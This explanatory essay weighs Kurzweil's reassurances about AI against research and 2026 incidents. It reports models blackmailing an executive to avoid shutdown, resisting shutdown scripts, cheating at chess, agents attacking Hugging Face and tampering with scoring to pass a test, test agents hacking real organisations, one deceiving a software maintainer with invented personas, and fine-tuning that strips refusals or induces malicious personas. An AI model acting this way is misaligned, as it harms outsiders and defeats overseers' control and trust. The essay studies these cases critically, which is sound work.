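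In his 2010 essay, Hibbard argued that people are born roughly equal in intelligence, but artificial minds come in many sizes. If people's intelligence depends on how large a brain they can afford, and their wealth depends on their intelligence, the poor can never catch up. The best minds might speak languages that ordinary people cannot learn, and the law might come to treat ordinary people as it now treats children or animals. Intelligent machines could also give dictators robot armies that nobody could defeat.

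Although Hibbard rejected Kurzweil's reassurance, he agreed that machines would serve people, "but not necessarily all humans". He was therefore warning mainly about human misuse, and merging people with machines would make that worse by giving cruel or greedy people more capable minds. A complete merger could prevent the war between humans and machines that Kurzweil finds unrealistic, but only if it were finished before anyone built a powerful AI separate from people. The state of implants in 2026 makes that very unlikely.

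### AI in a billion hands

Kurzweil wrote in his *Time* essay that real AI is already "in 1 billion or 2 billion hands", unlike the single AI that people fight over in films. In the Computer History Museum interview, he cited the 1991 coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev as a reason to find this reassuring. The plotters seized the central television and radio station, but people with fax machines and early e-mail kept one another informed, and the coup failed. Kurzweil says he predicted in the 1980s that decentralised communication would bring down the Soviet Union.

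Most people who use AI don't control it the way an owner controls a fax machine. A chatbot usually runs on its developer's computers, and the developer can change its behaviour for every user overnight. If training has left a flaw in the model, every user gets the same flaw. In this respect, one model used by a billion people is closer to the single AI of the films than to a billion independent AIs.

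People have more control over an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the numbers that training produced and anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. These models are good, but the best models are closed. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports that Xiaomi put its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the leading open model, at 46.3 on the same index, about 80% as high. The index doesn't measure how much power that difference confers, but it does show that the public cannot run or inspect the strongest systems. The largest open models also need servers that few individuals own.

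Companies keep some abilities from the public. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is the opposite of Kurzweil's idea of AI in a billion hands. Limiting access keeps dangerous abilities from the few people who would misuse them. If one person in ten million would use AI to start an epidemic, a billion users would include a hundred such people.

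Kurzweil has accepted this reasoning in another field. Hibbard points out that in October 2005, Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. That same year, Kurzweil recommended in his book an open free market as the best way for AI to absorb human values. If AI could be as dangerous as a virus, he needs to explain why it should be so much more widely available.

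One answer in the *Time* essay is that people are becoming less violent. Kurzweil cites Steven Pinker's finding that the rate of death in war has fallen several hundredfold in six centuries, and he expects conflicts between groups with AI to follow the trend. But a falling average is weak evidence about the worst case, because murder rates can keep falling while a new technology lets one murderer kill millions.

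Wide access to strong AI would make it harder for one government or company to dominate everyone else. It might also help against a hostile AI, since people could use many independent systems to resist it. But wide access would do little against an indifferent AI if the systems shared the same flaw, and it would help individuals who want to do harm.

### A smarter AI on our side

Kurzweil remarked that only a still smarter AI could protect people from a hostile one. If such a guardian worked, it would be the most complete protection on his list, because it could stop hostile machines, indifferent machines and human attackers. But it would have to be loyal, and he did not explain how anyone could be sure of that.

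If developers knew how to make a very intelligent AI reliably loyal, they could use the method on every AI they built. They would then need a guardian only against machines that careless or malicious people had built without it. If they didn't know how, the guardian would be a second dangerous machine, more capable than the first. Good behaviour in tests would not prove the guardian loyal, since an agent may comply only while it would lose too much by resisting. In the podcast interview that Fortune quotes, Altman said he gets nervous when he hears that people think they have solved alignment well enough because "their model is a nice guy".

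A second AI can still reduce the risk if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being disloyal. If the causes are unrelated, both are disloyal only 1% of the time. If both learned their goals by the same method, and one flaw in that method accounts for every failure, they fail together and the risk stays at 10%. Developers therefore have a reason to train the guardian differently from the system it watches, even if that makes it less capable.

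A guard AI may not need to be more capable than the system it watches, because checking work is often easier than doing it. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested this in *AI Control* (2023). They assumed GPT-4 might deliberately hide a flaw in the programs it wrote, and had GPT-3.5, a weaker model they trusted, pick out the most suspicious programs for people to examine. This caught many sabotaged programs, but it doesn't show that the method would work against a system far more intelligent than both its guards and the human reviewers.

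Kurzweil thought safeguards would not work because, as he wrote in 2005, a greater intelligence "will always find a way to circumvent measures" devised by a lesser one. Hibbard replied that it won't if its designers make it not want to. He proposed using AIs that comply with regulations to detect and eliminate those that don't, and compared this to Kurzweil's own plans for defending against engineered viruses. The proposal is sensible, but designers would still have to work out how to give the first compliant AI the right goals.

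Even a loyal guardian might respond too slowly. Kurzweil models a good defence on antivirus software, which he called a "technological immune system". He told the Computer History Museum in 2009 that protection from a new software virus arrived within hours, and that nobody had taken down any portion of the internet "for even a second" in ten years. In fact, the Slammer worm infected most of the world's vulnerable computers within about ten minutes in January 2003 and cut off much of South Korea's internet access for hours.

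A defence also has to reach the people who need it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for the weakness that the WannaCry attack exploited that May, but many organisations had not installed it, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments. Biological defences take even longer to deliver. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, much as Kurzweil had predicted for medicines, but the American regulator did not authorise it until December. Most of that time went on testing and manufacture, which a cleverer designer would not have shortened much.

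An attacker needs to find only one weakness and can choose when to use it. Defenders have some advantages too. An AI that finds software flaws can repair them before anyone exploits them, and a company can usually give its own security staff access to a new model first. Which side gains more probably varies by field, because people who cooperate can repair software everywhere in days but can't strengthen eight billion immune systems that quickly.

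A guardian strong enough to stop every threat would also be dangerous, as the fictional defence system Colossus was. Kurzweil wanted swarms of microscopic robots to defend against other microscopic robots, and Bill Joy warned that the defenders might attack the world they were supposed to protect, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. Kurzweil answered that people are still better off with an immune system than without one. In an imaginary conversation in his book, Charles Darwin asks what would happen if a hacker altered the defenders' software, and Kurzweil's character can only say that people will have to be careful about that.

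### Guidelines and institutions

Kurzweil's example of successful rules comes from research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists asked colleagues to suspend some of these experiments because they feared a modified microbe might escape and spread disease. About 140 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed to let most of the work resume under strict conditions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and scientists were to avoid the most dangerous experiments.

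Kurzweil wrote in 2014 that the resulting guidelines had worked very well, with no significant problems, accidental or intentional, in 39 years. This overstates the record, because in 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial after his immune system reacted to the modified virus that carried the gene. Still, the epidemic that the scientists feared never came. The guidelines may deserve some of the credit, but the experiments also proved less dangerous than expected, and the American authorities relaxed the rules within a few years. The safety record alone isn't enough to determine whether the guidelines or the lower risk mattered more.

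Asilomar also had advantages that AI lacks. Many of the biologists depended on public money, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made its guidelines a condition of funding. AI companies depend on investors who expect a return. The biologists could do useful research with weakened bacteria that never left the laboratory, while an AI company earns nothing from a model until people use it.

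Kurzweil suggested that AI developers clearly define each program's mission and build in encrypted safeguards against unauthorised use. The safeguards are aimed at human misuse, although Kurzweil noted in 2005 how easily people defeat the copy protection on music files. They would not stop an authorised system from pursuing the wrong goal. Colossus had a clear mission, so defining the mission clearly would not necessarily prevent this either.

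Guidelines work best at preventing accidents by people who want to follow them. Kurzweil pointed out in the Computer History Museum interview that a bioterrorist will not observe the Asilomar rules. Commercial rivalry creates a milder version of the same problem, because a company that would like to be careful may fear losing to one that isn't. AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar in 2017 and endorsed 23 principles. One is that developers should cooperate so that competition doesn't lead them to cut corners on safety, but nobody can punish a company for ignoring it.

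The voluntary commitments of 2026 show that companies will take some precautions but can easily change their minds. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The biologists' pause, by comparison, lasted for months and extended to laboratories in many countries. In September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is not legally binding.

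Binding law has made uneven progress. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that selects job applicants, have been delayed until December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents, takes effect in January 2027, two years before Kurzweil expects human-level AI.

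Kurzweil would not be surprised that the outcome depends on politics, since he called work on "our human governance and social institutions" the most important way to keep AI safe, ahead of any technical measure. He was right to rank it first, because institutions also decide who gets brain implants, who can use the strongest models and who inspects a guardian. But in *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job* (Lev-Ram, 2017), he based his confidence on history, saying that technology has helped people more than it has hurt them. History offers little reassurance about extinction, because any generation that can look back on it has survived so far.

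Enforceable rules are the only one of Kurzweil's protections that governments could put in place soon without a scientific breakthrough. They could reduce human misuse by restricting access to dangerous abilities and making developers liable for negligence. They could also reduce the risk from hostile and indifferent AI by requiring developers to test models before release and withhold any that fail. This would work only if the tests show how a model will behave once it is free to act.

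## Have real AI systems behaved like the machines in films?

HAL kills most of its crew after learning that they may disconnect it. In 2025 researchers tested how language models would respond to similar news. Some resorted to blackmail, and others disabled the script that would have shut them down. In 2026 AI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the computers of real companies.

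Some of these systems may have been mistaken rather than hostile or indifferent. A mistaken AI does harm because it misunderstands its situation, for instance by taking a real company's computers for part of an exercise. Correct information would stop it, whereas an indifferent AI would do the same thing even if it knew all the facts.

### Blackmail in a staged office

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) came closest to the plot of *2001*. Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers, each as an email assistant at an invented company. The instructions gave the model a goal, such as promoting American industry. It could learn from the company's emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five that afternoon. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

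The researchers varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal and whether the model faced replacement. When both pressures were present, leading models used blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs, VentureBeat reported. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. With neither pressure, blackmail nearly disappeared. Explicitly instructing the models not to use people's private affairs as leverage reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

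If we take their behavior at face value, these models were indifferent to Johnson. They threatened him because his plans conflicted with their goal, and they left him alone when nothing conflicted with it. A model that wanted to hurt him could have exposed the affair in every version of the test.

According to Fortune (2025), the researchers thought the similar results across different developers' models pointed to a fundamental risk in language models that act as agents. But all the models faced the same scenario, and the researchers acknowledged forcing them into "binary choices between failure and harm". An assistant in a real office would usually have other options, such as raising its objection with somebody else. The 96% figure is therefore the rate in a rare combination of circumstances, in which an assistant can read private email, finds a damaging secret, faces imminent shutdown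 and has hardly any acceptable way to object. It doesn't measure how often that combination would arise. It also comes from a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

### Refusing to shut down

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether models would allow themselves to be shut down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) considers this study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive of its kind. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned them that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems, which some did by overwriting the script.

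The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the user's message told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the message added that it should comply even if this interrupted its work. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the message put the shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

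A team at Google DeepMind then ran the test again with three leading models and told them exactly how to shut themselves down, by continuing to ask for the next problem. The resistance disappeared, even when the team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. Nathan has the same plan for Ava in *Ex Machina*, and a machine that valued its own survival should have resisted harder. A wish to survive is therefore a poor explanation of the models' earlier behavior. More likely, they were trying to follow instructions but misjudged which of two conflicting ones came first. That explanation fits Grok 4 less well, since it still resisted in two runs out of three after the instruction had settled the conflict.

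Thorstad gives further reasons for caution: nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept running, the study used a single task, and most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. The last point is true only of the runs with an explicit instruction to comply. Without that instruction, the models that resisted most were also the most capable, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. It also took several attempts to find the wording that worked, and an operator in an emergency may have time for only one.

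### Were the models playing a part?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, questions whether experiments like these reveal what models are inclined to do. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

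The most famous of the apes, a chimpanzee called Washoe, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and many researchers believed that apes were about to talk. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest sentence used 16 signs to beg for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers studying AI scheming have also relied too much on striking anecdotes, used too few control conditions and prompted the behaviour they were looking for.

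GPT-4 reportedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that keeps out bots, and falsely told the worker it was blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on GPT-4's behalf because the model couldn't browse. Nobody has published the full exchange, so outsiders can't tell how much else the researcher suggested.

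Summerfield and colleagues object to the shutdown tests because the models received contradictory instructions to solve as many problems as possible and to shut down. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might switch between the two, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity. DeepMind's result supports this objection, since the resistance disappeared once the instructions no longer conflicted.

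The dessert example doesn't fit the blackmail study as well, because no instruction told the models to threaten anyone. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the scenario led the models to blackmail by closing off other ways of reaching the goal and putting them under strong pressure, which is conceded in the study's supplementary material. They compare a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. The gangster's willingness to break someone's knees isn't evidence of what the actor wants or how he behaves at home.

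One result of the blackmail study is some evidence against this reading. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. If the model had been playing along with the researchers, it should have blackmailed the executive at least as often when it recognised the test. But its statements may not reflect what determined its behaviour. A model might also behave better whenever it suspects that someone is watching, in which case tests would make models look safer than they are.

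Summerfield and colleagues accept some of the field's findings, such as that o3 cheated at chess by trying to rewrite the positions of the pieces in 74% of its games against a stronger program. They do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They ask for frequencies instead of anecdotes, and for evidence from situations that nobody designed to produce bad behaviour, and some of both emerged in the summer of 2026.

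### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own findings on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked.

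OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone, break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's designers estimate that between 30% and 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, although nobody intended this. While looking for ways to cheat, agents with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days.

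In fiction, Colossus and the war computers behind AM also join forces with their counterparts. OpenAI's agents, however, used their connection to work on passing the test. They quickly found a way to produce the required data without breaking into anything, but they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject the data. They tried to alter their records, replace the targets and tamper with the scoring. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the scoring worked.

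METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their fellow agents. An agent could have several motives. METR's table lists seven kinds, and none is a wish to damage Hugging Face or to hurt anyone.

The agents didn't realize that OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to defeat. They could have handed in their data and passed without attacking anybody. But they knew what they were doing to Hugging Face. Many wrote that the attack lay outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This fits the definition of an indifferent AI almost exactly, because the agents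 did harm to get a test score and gave the victim's interests very little weight.

The agents gave those interests some weight, which machines in films rarely do. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen access but avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines. A third asked the group whether it could email a real researcher to request data, but another agent vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the email was never sent. However, METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

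The agents also differed from film machines in how they treated their own survival. HAL and Skynet kill to keep running, while dozens of experiments on the message board required an agent to risk ending its own run or failing its own task so that others could learn. One agent was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Many of the volunteers had little to lose, since they had almost used up their time or believed the scoring program would reject them anyway. Even so, self-preservation did not dominate their behaviour. What spread through the group was a readiness to help other agents. One OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that the company may have trained this into them for legitimate teamwork.

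This readiness made the agents more dangerous as a group than individually. Only a small minority of the agents in the test found the message board, but more than 90% of the 533 already active there before the attack quickly joined it. An operator who estimated the risk from the behaviour of agents working alone would have missed this effect.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in its findings on motive. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the attackers. These copies made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing. Nobody had time to check the motive counts carefully. The investigation also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse if the test had given them a reason to.

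### Anthropic's breaches and the British tests

OpenAI's first disclosure of the attack, on 21 July, led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of a total of three real organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests.

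In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise, and took login details and several hundred rows of data. Its reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company as real in all four runs, but it didn't stop in any of them. In two, it decided that the company must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. Early on, it had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, but stopped when it realized that the target was real.

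The research model was mistaken, and correct information stopped it. Mythos 5 was also mistaken, though conveniently so, and Anthropic says it went further than a well-behaved model should have, whatever it believed. Opus 4.7 was at least partly indifferent, because it had the relevant fact and carried on. Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models pursued a goal of its own, and attributed the incidents more to faulty test arrangements than to misalignment. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it planned a review by METR. Its evidence for the false belief is strong, because its own instructions created it, but this doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the belief was false.

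AISI, the institute where Summerfield and colleagues had written their critique, soon had an incident of its own. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system and stopped the test within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

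In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and invented several people to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve it, and AISI found no evidence of actual harm. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

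AISI had allowed internet access and asked for the developers' safety filters to be turned off because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents did not escape from AISI's systems or try to. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the problem within the rules. The error does not fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs the agent broke the rules even though it had everything it needed for the intended solution. AISI attributes the deception to persistence in a difficult task. It could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real, so the agent may have been mistaken about this, indifferent to it, or each at different times.

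Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two other testing organisations, including AISI, announced on the same day in August that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried to break into outside systems, sometimes successfully.

### How much of the sceptical case survives?

The complaint about anecdotes mostly doesn't apply to these incidents, because investigators also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, as Terrace did for Nim. The counts vary so much with circumstances that a single "rate of misbehaviour" for a model would mean very little. Something went wrong in six of Anthropic's runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 must account for nine of the ten bad runs, which is about one in five of its 43 runs. Mythos 5 was also among the models in Anthropic's sample, but Anthropic tells its models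 in most such tests that they have no internet access, while AISI had deliberately left the internet open.

The role-play objection is much weaker when the victims are real. An actor playing a burglar is harmless on stage, but if he robs a real house, the owner loses her property whatever he thought he was doing. The maintainer in AISI's case had to deal with real malicious code, and the victims in Anthropic's case had their data taken. If the question is whether AI systems can hurt people, it matters little whether the model was sincere or in character.

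An agent's reason for attacking matters when predicting how it will behave elsewhere. If Mythos 5 attacked real computers because it was playing a hacker in an exercise, it may be no danger when it handles someone's accounts. All these agents were taking hacking tests, which reward breaking into things, and most ran without the filters that protect the public versions. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The impossible tasks in ExploitGym also put agents under pressure, much as the blackmail study did, although by accident. Agents doing ordinary office work might behave far better, but we can't tell from these incidents.

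The Hugging Face attack is the hardest case for the sceptics. Nobody wrote a scenario in which agents would find one another, organise hundreds of attackers and target an outside company, and under the instructions only the specified flaw would count. In their reasoning, the agents also described the attack as outside the task, so it is hard to argue that they were following instructions or playing an assigned role.

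Summerfield and colleagues would still have grounds to question the language people use to describe these events. METR writes that agents "believed" and "wanted" things and felt altruistic, and it bases these descriptions on the agents' written reasoning. Researchers dispute how well such text reflects the process that produces a model's actions. In this case the actions fit the text, because agents that wrote about the scoring program also spent days trying to learn about it. But subtler judgements, such as whether an agent's ethical doubts were sincere, rest on the text alone.

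### Hostility, indifference and ability

The clearest sign of hostility is harm that serves no other purpose, like AM's torture of its survivors. None of these cases involved such harm. The blackmail stopped when the threat was removed, the attackers of Hugging Face were trying to get a test score, and the agent that deceived a volunteer did so to complete its exercise. This is good evidence that the systems investigators examined were not hostile, but weaker evidence about AI systems in general, because the investigators were explaining particular incidents and were not looking for hatred.

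Indifference is much better documented, although the agents were less consistently indifferent than a machine that cares only about digits of pi would be. Some held back, and one stopped. Their values seem to have included some concern for outsiders, but it was too weak to outweigh the task, or it gave way once other agents had set an example. Developers may find weak concern easier to correct than none at all, but the difference would have mattered little to the victims of the July attack.

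The agents' ability was uneven. Claude got into the three organisations by basic means, such as exploiting weak passwords, and Mythos 5 spent part of its run trying and failing to get money for a phone number. The agents that attacked Hugging Face duplicated one another's work, ignored one another's requests to wait and saw patterns in random computer resets. By 13 July they still had no general method of fooling the scoring program, which had been their goal from the start. None of these systems came close to overpowering anyone who was paying attention. Yet METR judged that the group had reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even over a long run.

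People provided most of the protection. PyPI, the public library to which Mythos 5 had uploaded its software, removed the package automatically after about an hour, but in AISI's worst case a human maintainer read the code and rejected it. AISI warns that in several instances the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup. An agent with the same motives that was better at making bad code look harmless might have got its code approved.

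## Can an AI come to want harm, and do stories contribute?

The agents that broke into real companies in 2026 were trying to get test results. A hostile AI like AM would need to have harm itself as its aim. A person could give an AI that aim, training could produce it by accident, or the AI could pick it up from stories about hostile machines.

### A person gives the order

Auto-GPT is a program that lets a language model plan and carry out its own steps towards a goal. In 2023, a user told it to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality", and published a video of the attempt. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, the bot, called ChaosGPT, researched nuclear weapons and tried to recruit other AI agents to help. At that point, its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

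The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* explains that ChaosGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could browse the web, save files and run code. The user had also told it to act as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Futurism quotes one of its plans, which was to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about the results and then work the weapons into its long-term strategy. It focused on the Tsar Bomba, an old Soviet nuclear weapon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* pointed out that the worst it could do was tweet about the bomb, because it had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate such a weapon.

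Agents have become much more capable since then. Those built with Auto-GPT struggled to plan ahead and kept repeating their mistakes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together for days and got into the company's systems. A new ChaosGPT running on a model as capable as theirs could do serious damage to computers, though it would still face Eric Xing's objection that a working virus takes far more than a good design.

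Anyone who controls the model can still easily give the order. Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests like this, but further training can remove the refusals. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that OpenAI made for its own tests. Its developers took the refusals out of its training examples and then rewarded it for answering every request. Outsiders can try the same with an open-weight model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) cites several studies in which a small, cheap round of further training weakened a model's safeguards, sometimes even when the new examples were harmless.

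The malice in ChaosGPT came from its user, so this is a case of a person misusing an obedient AI. The distinction between misuse and a hostile AI would matter less if the user lost control. An agent that kept trying to destroy humanity after its user had changed his mind would behave like a hostile AI, even if it had developed no malice of its own.

### Bad code and a bad character

Training can also make a model malicious when nobody has asked it to be. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model a short round of extra training on only about 6,000 examples. Each example was a request for programming help with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. When they then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming, some of its answers proposed that AIs should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous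 advice. When asked about AI characters in fiction, it praised Skynet and AM. On eight questions chosen to bring out the effect, about a fifth of its answers were harmful.

Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. They compared the model with two others. One was trained on secure code and gave almost no harmful answers. The other was trained on the same flawed code, but in its examples the user had asked for the flaws to teach a computer security class. It did not become broadly harmful either, so the change depended on the apparent reason for writing the flawed code and not on the code alone.

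Other researchers have found the same effect with other kinds of bad examples. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. They asked each model the eight questions 30 times and had another model grade the answers. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on good answers in the same fields gave at most one misaligned answer in 240.

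Wang and colleagues at OpenAI added car maintenance, personal finance, mathematics and other subjects. They trained a version of GPT-4o on wrong advice about cars. When they asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. In another experiment, they gave a model no bad examples but rewarded it for wrong answers, and it also became misaligned. A reward is only a number and can't teach a model what a villain is like, so the training probably strengthened something the model had already learned.

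The leading explanation is that this something is a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, so a user who talks to a chatbot is dealing with something like a character in a story the model is writing. If the training examples show the Assistant handing out sabotaged code, a character who would do that fits them better than an honest one, and such a character would do other bad things too.

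A small calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that its Assistant is honest and a 1% probability that it is malicious. An honest Assistant leaves a serious flaw in its code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 80% of the time. After one flawed answer, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises from 1% to 45%, and after two it is over 98%. But if the user has asked for flawed code, an honest Assistant would supply it as often as a malicious one, so the probability stays at 1%. Training doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but it accounts for both of Betley's main results, that bad behaviour spread from code to other topics and that it didn't spread when the user wanted the flawed code for a class.

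Anthropic researchers got a similar result with cheating, according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). A model that learned to cheat in training became misaligned in other ways. This wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers used additional documents to break the link between cheating and being bad, presumably because cheating was no longer evidence about the model's character.

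### Evidence from inside the models

Wang and colleagues also looked for the character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Of the 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand whose activity had risen most after bad training and tested which ones changed the model's behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". When they raised its activity in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. Lowering it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

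Several of the other nine strongest features responded to fiction or sarcasm, including sarcastic fan fiction and scenes of conflict from popular franchises. For some misaligned models, the new role even appeared by name in their written reasoning, as a "bad boy persona" or as DAN, a character users had invented to get chatbots to break their rules.

Vetter and colleagues confirmed the main result in models from other companies. In Google's Gemma 3, one feature responds to attempts to put a chatbot into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Raising it in a well-behaved model made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after the worst of the bad training. Raising a feature in Gemma 2 produced the line "One world, one people, all worshipping me". Raising features picked at random had almost no effect, so merely disturbing the model doesn't explain the result.

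Costa and Vicente think that a change of character only partly explains what bad training does to a model. They asked models to answer questionnaires in the role of 100 different people, ten times for each question. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the most extreme answer 73% of the time, up from 19%. It also contradicted itself more when it answered the same question again in the same role. They conclude that bad training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. But training on secure code had some of the same effects, raising the share of extreme answers to 48%, so part of the damage comes from any narrow training.

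Exact rates of emergent misalignment may also be unreliable. In *Position*, a 2026 paper on research into humanlike failures in AI, Vansh Gupta and colleagues at ETH Zurich graded one set of answers in several reasonable ways and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and 5.9% of its coherent answers were graded as misaligned. Comparing rates from different studies is therefore risky. The gap Vetter and colleagues found is more trustworthy because it was large and the same grader marked both groups of models.

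These models come closer to film villains than the agents in the 2026 incidents did. Giving a stranger bad advice doesn't help a model complete a task or avoid being switched off, so it counts as harm that serves no other purpose. But a malicious written answer is far less than a plan to cause harm, and most of the models' answers were still harmless.

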